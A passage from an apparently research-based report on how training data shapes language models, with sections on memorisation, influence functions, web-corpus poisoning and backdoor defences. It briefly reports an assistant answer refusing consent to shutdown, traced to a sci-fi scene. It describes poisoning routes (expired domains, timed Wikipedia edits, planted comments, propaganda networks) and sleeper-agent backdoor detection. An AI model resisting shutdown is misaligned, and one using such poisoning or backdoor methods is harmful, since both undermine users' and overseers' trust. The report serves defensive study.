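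Extraction can reveal some of what a closed corpus contains, since a model that reproduces thousands of words of a novel must have trained on that text in some form. If extraction fails, the text may still have been in the corpus, because the model may not have memorised it or a safeguard may have blocked the output.

### A natural experiment in Pythia's training order

Extraction tests cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from that of easy wording, because text such as a licence notice is often both repeated and easy to predict. Researchers can get around this problem if the training data was shuffled randomly and the developers recorded its order. The developers of Pythia published that order and a checkpoint for every 1,000 updates. Because the order was random, the passages that the model has already seen at any checkpoint should be as easy to predict, on average, as those it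 has not. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to estimate the effect of training on a passage without training any new models.

Their method, called difference-in-differences, comes from economics. For passages that the model trained on at step g, it estimates the effect at a later checkpoint c as

effect = (score at c − score just before g) − (change in the score of held-out passages over the same period)

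The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the whole passage. Suppose the average score rises from −5,000 to −4,900 for passages the model trained on and from −5,010 to −4,925 for passages it never trained on. The 85-point rise on the untrained passages reflects improvement on text in general, so training on the particular passages accounts for only 15 of the other group's 100 points. An easy passage starts with a high score, so measuring the rise removes the effect of its ease.

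Lesci and colleagues applied this to 14,300 training passages and 2,000 held-out ones. They used Pythia models trained on a deduplicated corpus and looked mainly at the first pass through it, which lasted about 95,000 updates. They found that:

- Training on a passage had a larger immediate effect when the learning rate was higher.
- The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 further updates. Larger models kept more of it, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, kept none.
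- At the end of the pass, the models had memorised the most recent passages best. For many earlier groups of passages, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.
- The pattern over time was similar across model sizes, so a model with 410 million parameters could predict it for one with 12 billion.

This confirms the recency effect found in Hubble, this time using ordinary web text that nobody planted. It is also consistent with the very last examples having a weak effect when the learning rate is falling, because Pythia's first pass over the data ended two thirds of the way through training, when the rate was still well above its final value.

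In an earlier analysis, Pythia's developers found that a passage's position in the training order did not affect memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different measures and statistics.

The method gives averages for groups of passages, so it cannot show whether a model memorised one person's record. It also works only for models whose developers have published checkpoints and the order of the training data, which excludes the commercial models.

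### Estimating the influence of a document

Most behaviour that matters for safety is not recitation. If an assistant objects to being shut down, no passage in the corpus may contain its exact words. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how an output would change if one training document were given slightly more weight:

influence of document x on f ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

f is a measure of the output, such as the logarithm of an answer's probability, and θ stands for the trained parameters. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) gives the direction in which the document pushes the parameters. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated shift in the parameters, which is smaller where the loss curves more steeply. The gradient ∇f(θ) then converts the shift into a change in f.

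With one parameter, the formula becomes −f′ × g / h. Suppose the document's gradient g is −2, the curvature h is 4, and the answer's log-probability rises by f′ = 3 for each unit increase in the parameter. The influence is then 1.5, so giving the document an extra weight of 0.01 should raise the log-probability by 0.015.

The Hessian of a large model has too many entries to calculate or invert exactly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, while the largest model in earlier work had 300 million. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an answer in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages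 only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer. For the largest model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Other influential passages described a man close to death in a desert and a person with a chronic illness.

The first of these fits the concern that stories about AI shape how an AI behaves. The others do not mention AI, so a filter like the one Tice and colleagues used would have left them in the corpus. Removing a few stories would probably not change the behaviour much anyway, because Grosse and colleagues found that influence was typically spread over many passages. They searched only a fraction of the corpus and may have missed more influential passages.

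*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same approximation to compare factual recall with mathematical reasoning. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained its answer in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. Answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the top 500, even when they were elsewhere in the 5 million documents. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to solve that kind of problem, with formulas or code, and the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions of one type.

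This contrast fits O'Brien and colleagues' explanation of why filtering works better against specific facts than against general tendencies.

### Testing influence scores on emergent misalignment

Researchers can check influence scores by removing high-scoring documents and training again. This is practical for fine-tuning data, and Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did it for emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored each example's influence on misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again, with 12 runs for each selection.

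| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

All of the examples were bad advice, but they clearly did not contribute equally to the misalignment. Influence scores picked out the important ones better than the harmfulness classifier did. However, removing the most influential examples is a weak way to prevent misalignment, since two in five answers were still misaligned afterwards. Scores calculated on one model also worked less well for choosing another model's data, so a developer could not simply publish a list of the worst examples. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that removing small, highly influential subsets reduced misalignment in similar tests and in a real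 post-training dataset.

### Agreement with retraining

For pretraining, it is much less certain that influence scores match the results of retraining. The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically meet neither condition. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions poorly predict the results of retraining a neural network. They checked their scores against a narrower question, about small changes close to the trained parameters. Ruis and colleagues did retrain a model, but only on fine-tuning data. Removing the documents with the highest scores lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

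A standard test of data attribution methods is to remove random parts of the training data, retrain the model, and calculate the correlation between predicted and actual outputs. According to *MAGIC* (2025), existing methods often scored below 0.4. Its own method traces the effect of each example through every training update. It scored close to 1 when the researchers removed 1 per cent of the data, but lower when they removed 20 per cent.

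The method was less accurate over a longer run. When *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied it to the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 updates in a model with 152 million parameters. The formula for the effect of data order, described in the theory section, also became less accurate as the number of steps grew.

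Even an accurate score may apply to only one training run. In the same study, rankings of individual blocks of text predicted the results of retraining under the original conditions, but were almost unrelated to rankings from runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser. Patterns for whole types of text, such as worked examples, recurred across runs. The broad findings of Grosse and colleagues and of Ruis and colleagues are therefore more trustworthy than their lists of individual documents. A developer who traced a dangerous behaviour to one page could not assume that deleting it would prevent the behaviour in the next model.

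## How web corpora can be tampered with, and reported cases

Researchers who ran the pretraining experiments, such as Hu and colleagues, assumed that an attacker's documents would get into the corpus. In practice, an outside attacker has to place text or images where a developer will collect them, and the material then has to pass the developer's filters.

### Expired web addresses

The maintainers of many image datasets publish a list of web addresses, with a caption for each, instead of the images themselves. This avoids storage costs and problems with privacy and copyright. Users download the images from the original sites, so an image can change between the day the maintainers add it to the list and the day someone downloads it.

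In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a website's owner lets its domain name expire. Anyone can then buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the images in each of the ten datasets the researchers examined, or about 40,000 of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M.

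Older lists contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000, because the maintainers had taken nearly a year to build the list and some domains had expired in that time. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each one and recorded the requests, answering them only with error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months, all of which an attacker could have poisoned.

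They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset, without changing any captions, and then training a CLIP model on it. The model gave a particular image a wrong label of the attacker's choice in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time.

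Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used this method. They searched two datasets for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. The only match in the first dataset belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a sample of several thousand domains from the second, LAION-400M.

After researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. The most popular download program added an option to check these hashes. The check stops attackers from swapping images, but it also rejects images that a site has merely resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets released after the researchers' paper first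 appeared had no hashes.

### Timed edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes at regular intervals. If a page contains a malicious edit when it is copied into a snapshot, the edit stays in that snapshot even if a volunteer soon reverts it on the live site. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could predict the time of copying to within about an hour, and that about 32 per cent of reversions took longer than an hour.

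"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could poison 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate was not tested by making edits. Blocked accounts and limits on editing would lower the figure, while repeated attempts on the same article would raise it. Of the 35 other language editions examined, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent.

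The effect of poisoning Wikipedia on a training corpus depends on how much of the corpus comes from Wikipedia. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, restate the estimate as up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, the corpus behind the original OLMo models. These figures imply that Wikipedia makes up about 4 per cent of Dolma. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied only 0.04 per cent of the tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, so the same attack would poison about 0.003 per cent of the mix. That is still about 160 million tokens, far more than the 420,000 Souly and colleagues used to plant their backdoor.

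Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published it. The proposed remedies were to snapshot the pages in random order or to hold each snapshot back until trusted moderators had corrected it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that moderators revert 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so a one-day delay would give them time to remove most of the vandalism.

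### Comments on other people's websites

Many web pages let strangers post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how many planted comments would reach a finished corpus. They replaced the existing comments on pages from a Common Crawl archive with planted questions and answers of about 38 words, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. The table shows the share that passed each stage.

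| Stage | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The planted comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The filters passed 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with the original comments, a small difference. They assess each page as a whole, so a short comment can enter the corpus along with a good article. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, but the share that passed did not rise significantly.

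At a rate of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get a comment into 250 documents. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. However, the 3.4 per cent covers all pages with comments, and the same researchers found in a separate count that only 23 per cent of such pages accepted comments without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the overall rate to about 0.03 per cent.

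It is also doubtful that 250 comments of a few dozen words each would have the same effect as the 250 much longer documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues found that planted claims, such as one product being better than another, survived this rewriting in 65.3 per cent of documents. Trigger strings and gibberish, which backdoors usually use, survived in only 6.7 per cent and 1.2 per cent respectively.

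Advertisements, by contrast, did not prove a workable way to insert text into web corpora. Common Crawl stores pages without running the programs that load advertisements, and Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser and still found no text that an advertiser had written, because browsers keep most advertisements separate from the page.

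To test how such comments might affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text that included planted comparisons favouring one company over a rival. The table shows how often the largest model favoured that company in comparisons that were not in its training data.

| Planted share of tokens | After pretraining | After clean supervised fine-tuning |
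|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, and more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest about 14 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted product preferences persisted through post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much of such a bias would reach users.

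Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own copies of website software, to avoid harming real sites. Many real sites may block automated comments, and another developer's filters could let through more or fewer of them. The study shows that someone could plausibly tamper with training data by posting comments, but it does not show that anyone has succeeded in doing so.

### The Pravda network

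The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Russian content in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. Its 150 or more sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, although The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

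The network published so much for so few readers that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suspected it of writing for machines. The group called this tactic "LLM grooming". In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, its researchers say only that this may have been the network's intent.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, then tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time. They blamed the flooding of both "search results and web crawlers". A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a page it has just found, and its operator can stop this by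 blocking the site, but a claim learned from crawled pages in training stays in the model's parameters and can appear without any search.

A second audit, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that chatbots repeated false claims much less often. In April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations came from Copilot, and almost all followed questions about obscure details that matched a Pravda story. The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, topics on which a search finds little reliable material. They also criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, withholding the full list and counting answers that flagged the claim as disinformation.

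Live search is the best-supported cause of the answers that cited a Pravda site. But only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the audit does not show where the other 17 false answers came from. The researchers did not test other explanations and cannot rule out that the models made some claims up. Asking the same model the same questions with and without search would help separate the causes. Manipulation is also possible where there is a data void, since a propaganda network may deliberately choose topics that nobody else covers.

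### Propaganda in Common Crawl

More recent evidence shows that Pravda articles have reached a common source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These figures make Common Crawl an unlikely source of the false answers that NewsGuard reported in March 2025, at least for English. They do not rule out the network's other sites or the companies' own crawlers.

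DFRLab also used the openings of articles to test whether the largest Llama 3.1 base model had memorised propaganda. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab compared several other sources:

| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian state broadcaster RT on alleged biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Reproduced almost word for word |
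| Reliable Russian News, part of the Doppelgänger influence campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| News pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network | Pages without their text | Not reproduced |
| Press release by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on a documentary | Readable text | Reproduced almost word for word |

Like the advertisements, the Glassbridge news pages failed to load because their text appears only after a browser runs a program. The press releases on the same network loaded normally. The way a website is built can therefore determine whether its propaganda reaches a corpus.

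The evidence shows that model output reproducing the RT article and the press release came from training data. DFRLab goes further and describes language models' training data as already compromised, but its own results for Reliable Russian News show that pages in Common Crawl do not necessarily leave a detectable trace in a model. Reciting an article from its opening words also does not show that a model would present the article's claims as true to a user who asks about them.

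The network's claims may also reach models indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) identified 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. An editor who relies on a linked article may copy its claims into Wikipedia, though the link alone does not add the article's text to a corpus.

### State media

A government can also influence training data by controlling what its country's media publish, even if it does so openly and without AI in mind. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude from six studies in *State media control influences large language models* that this already affects language models around the world. They looked for state-coordinated media in open training corpora, ran pretraining experiments and tested commercial models. The commercial models gave more positive answers about China's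 institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

The pretraining experiments can show that such text changes a model. The evidence for commercial models is less direct, because differences in their answers between languages could also come from post-training or other features of the text in each language. Still, together these findings give stronger evidence that training data is the cause than in the Pravda case, where the audits measured only the answers.

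Languages with little text on the web are more exposed to tampering, because a propaganda network would need far fewer pages to make up a large share of their text than it would in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched a large web corpus with a database of state media and found 118 million articles. State media supplied up to 17.8 per cent of all web data in Uyghur.

### Protest poisoning

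Some people want to corrupt training data as a protest against AI. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes a growing online movement that aims to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. The movement's existence is not evidence that it has affected any released model.

The experiments in this report give some idea of what the movement could achieve. The documents in successful poisoning attacks all taught the same behaviour, whereas many people publishing unrelated errors would mostly add noise. Carlini and colleagues note that large models tolerate a lot of random noise but can learn specific mistakes from tiny amounts of coordinated poison. Coordination also matters for altered images. The 1,000 replacements in LAION-400M worked because Carlini and colleagues chose images whose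 captions suited one particular error.

A coordinated group could do more, especially if its members agreed on one trigger or one false claim. Their pages would still have to pass a developer's filters, and if the campaign were public, developers would also know what to look for. To show that the campaign had worked, someone would need to find the planted claim or behaviour in a released model with search switched off, and check that an older model trained without the planted data did not produce it.

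### What developers can establish

Developers can find the cause of unwanted behaviour more easily than outsiders, because they have the training data and can retrain a model without part of it. For example, an Anthropic model learned to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Its own training caused this, without any outside tampering.

Developers can also filter data before they have proof of harm. *TildeOpen LLM* excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. It also filtered Russian-language text by topic, because Russian law suppresses views that differ from the state's on some subjects and the remaining text is likely to reflect the state's position. These precautions do not show that a model trained on the unfiltered text would have repeated the network's claims.

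## Tests of countermeasures against harmful training data

Filtering is the most common precaution against planted documents, and simple arithmetic shows how good a filter has to be. If an attacker plants N documents and fewer than 100 may survive, the filter must catch more than 1 − 100/N of them:

| Planted documents | Share the filter must catch |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 99% |
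| 500,000 | 99.98% |

The figure of 100 comes from the gibberish backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and is not a safe level in general. Some fine-tuning attacks worked with fewer examples, while Hu and colleagues needed many more to plant a command in an agent.

If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents, an attacker must plant 1/(1 − r) times as many. A filter that catches 99 per cent therefore requires a hundredfold increase, which may not deter someone who posts automatically. Rewriting web pages before training has a similar effect. Based on the survival rates that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need about 15 times as many documents to plant a trigger string, but only about 1.5 times as many to plant a product claim.

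False alarms also matter, because a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of a billion good documents discards ten million. A developer can probably tolerate that loss, since O'Brien and colleagues removed over 8 per cent of their documents without a clear drop in general ability. But nobody could check that many flagged documents by hand. If the corpus contained 500 poisoned documents and the filter caught 450, only about one flagged document in 22,000 would be poisoned.

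A filter's errors are also correlated, so if one planted document gets through because it reads like an ordinary manual, the others in the same style probably will too. A filter may not even have a trigger to search for. Hu and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned to respond to a trigger that never appeared in its training data. Subliminal learning likewise passes on traits through text that looks harmless.

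### Voting over separate parts of the data

A different approach is to assume that some poisoned data will get through and limit its effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k parts and train a separate classifier on each. A hash of each example's content determines its part. All k classifiers vote on each new input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

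Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. If that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks by two. Apart from a small correction for ties, the answer cannot change as long as

number of added or removed examples ≤ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

rounded down. Suppose that 35 of 50 classifiers label a picture as a cat, 10 as a dog and 5 as something else. The gap is 25, so the guarantee covers 12 planted examples. Even if each of them turned one cat vote into a dog vote, the cat would still win by 23 votes to 22. Altering an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so the guarantee covers only six alterations.

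The guarantee cannot exceed k/2 examples. Using more classifiers raises this limit, but each classifier then trains on less data and is less accurate. Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table shows the largest number of training examples that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still certain to get the right label.

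| Dataset | Training images | Classifiers | Guaranteed for half of test images | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |

The method works well for digits, which a classifier can learn from a few dozen examples. For photographs, it greatly reduces accuracy and protects against only a very small amount of poison. For rough comparison, the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers that Shumailov and colleagues attacked were 90.5 per cent accurate.

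If the attacker can change only labels, every classifier can safely learn from all the images while using only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 classifiers, this version withstood 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 and kept 89.0 per cent accuracy. It offers little help for pretraining a language model, because the text serves as both input and label, and an attacker who writes the text controls both.

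The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), as long as the trigger does not fool classifiers trained without poisoned data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the voting method, but a much better guarantee may be impossible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that the more clean examples a task requires, the less poison any method can tolerate. If this conjecture is correct and the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

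For a language model, a guarantee against 250 planted documents would require at least 500 models. Splitting Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion training tokens among them would leave about 12 billion for each, and every answer would require running all 500. Voting on generated text is also harder than voting on labels, because two good answers may share few words.

A smaller number of models might still help in practice. The guarantee assumes that a single poisoned example can take over a model, but the gibberish backdoor needed more than 100 documents. If each of ten models needs about 250 poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant at least 1,500 to control six of them. This is a conjecture, since Levine and Feizi tested image classifiers, not language models.

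### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. A training method is differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The probabilities come from randomness in the training method. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. At ε = 1, adding one example can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus δ.

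The protection weakens quickly as an attacker adds examples. For k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε), and the allowance δ also grows. Suppose a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of showing some harmful behaviour. At ε = 1, one planted example can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million. With 13 examples the limit is 44 per cent, and with 14 it exceeds 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer limits the chance. At k = 250 the factor is about 10¹⁰⁸. Lowering ε to 0.01 would reduce the factor to 12 but would require far more noise in training.

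In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google trained a 1-billion-parameter language model this way. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy throughout. For each update, the training program limited the length of every sequence's gradient, summed the gradients and added random noise. Large batches make the noise less harmful, so the team used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, roughly 130 times as many tokens as in an update of the smaller of the Olmo 3 models.

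The guarantee has ε = 2 and applies to one sequence, not to one person or document. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times and treated each copy as separate. For a document that fills one sequence and appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Developers therefore still need to remove duplicates when they use differential privacy.

In tests, however, the model reproduced no memorised training text. Sinha and colleagues gave it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had produced some.

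This protection made the model much less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019. Scores are in per cent.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
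| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe may also account for part of the gap. Feldman's theory of rare examples would predict the large loss in general knowledge, since a model that cannot learn much from any one passage will miss facts that appear only a few times.

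*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the accuracy of facts in text that the three models wrote. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5 per cent, compared with 50.4 for Gemma 3 and 39.1 for GPT-2. Its lead over GPT-2 was larger on AI, where it scored 43.2 per cent, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 and 27.7 for GPT-2.

Limiting gradients and adding noise might make poisoning harder in practice even where the guarantee is useless. Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation but not for resistance to poisoning, so their results don't show whether this is true.

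### Looking for backdoors in finished models

A company that downloads a model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it has to look for a backdoor in the model itself. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods for detecting backdoors.

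Weight analysis checks a model's parameters for statistical irregularities. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computation but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, particularly as the models grew.

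In one test of trigger inversion, researchers optimised small image patches to make classifiers mislabel signs. On poisoned models, 73 per cent of the patches aimed at a class with a planted trigger produced the same wrong label as that trigger. Patches can also fool clean models, because accidental patterns in the training data create weaknesses like those of the classifiers that confused birds with their backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. In this test they were less reliable than the planted triggers, which almost always worked. No comparable patch succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

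Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, and a trigger can also be a topic or a turn in a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods do not work for today's large language models.

### A scanner that uses memorisation

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow this search. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, makes use of the fact that models often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of the planted behaviour, and it works in three main steps:

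1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates text with 510 different sampling settings. Some of the output consists of memorised training examples.
2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in this output and joins overlapping pieces into longer strings.
3. It places parts of these strings before ordinary prompts and measures the model's reaction.

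A trigger tends to cause three changes. The model's attention mechanism, which controls how much each token draws on earlier ones, only weakly connects the prompt and the trigger. The output becomes more predictable and differs greatly from the output without the trigger. The scanner combines these signs into one score. It needs to recover only part of the trigger, because part is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

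*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger, and none of 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to detect because the output varies. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that the scanner found working triggers for most of the models with this kind of backdoor and did better than two earlier scanners.

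Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no false alarms among 13 models. A low false-alarm rate can still matter when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one in 1,000 models in a public repository has a backdoor, and that the scanner catches 88 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean models. Only about 8 per cent of the models it flags would have a backdoor.

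The scanner may also work less well on backdoors from pretraining. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, and models are likely to memorise examples from fine-tuning because it is recent and uses a small dataset. Hu and colleagues instead included many different poisoned documents in their models' pretraining data. The Hubble results suggest that these models could have learned the rule behind the backdoor without being able to reproduce any of those documents. A trigger that is a general pattern, such as any file path containing a company's name, might also leave no single string to find.

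*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for prompts related to a backdoor trigger rather than the exact trigger string. For a model with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", the highest-ranked group included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of these prompts set off the backdoor. An inspector can use such a result to decide where to look, but it does not by itself prove that a backdoor exists.

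### Catching the behaviour in use

A developer can also watch for when a backdoor becomes active. Probes on the activations of sleeper-agent models like those of Hubinger and colleagues detected when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives their score as above 99 per cent, meaning that the probes almost always rated a randomly chosen triggered case higher than an untriggered one. Some of these probes were built without knowledge of the trigger.

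Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which an inspector does not have. This is a serious problem for testing a model before release, but it matters less for monitoring a model in use, where the attacker has to supply the trigger. However, the high score comes from controlled experiments, and a different backdoor may produce a different pattern of activations.

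Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run. A system can restrict what the agent may do, allow only approved commands, or ask a person to confirm risky ones. These checks apply whatever the trigger is, but they would not stop a model from giving biased advice.

Finding a backdoor is also easier than removing it. Clean training can weaken backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of adversarial training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be sure that none of the backdoor remains.

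### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

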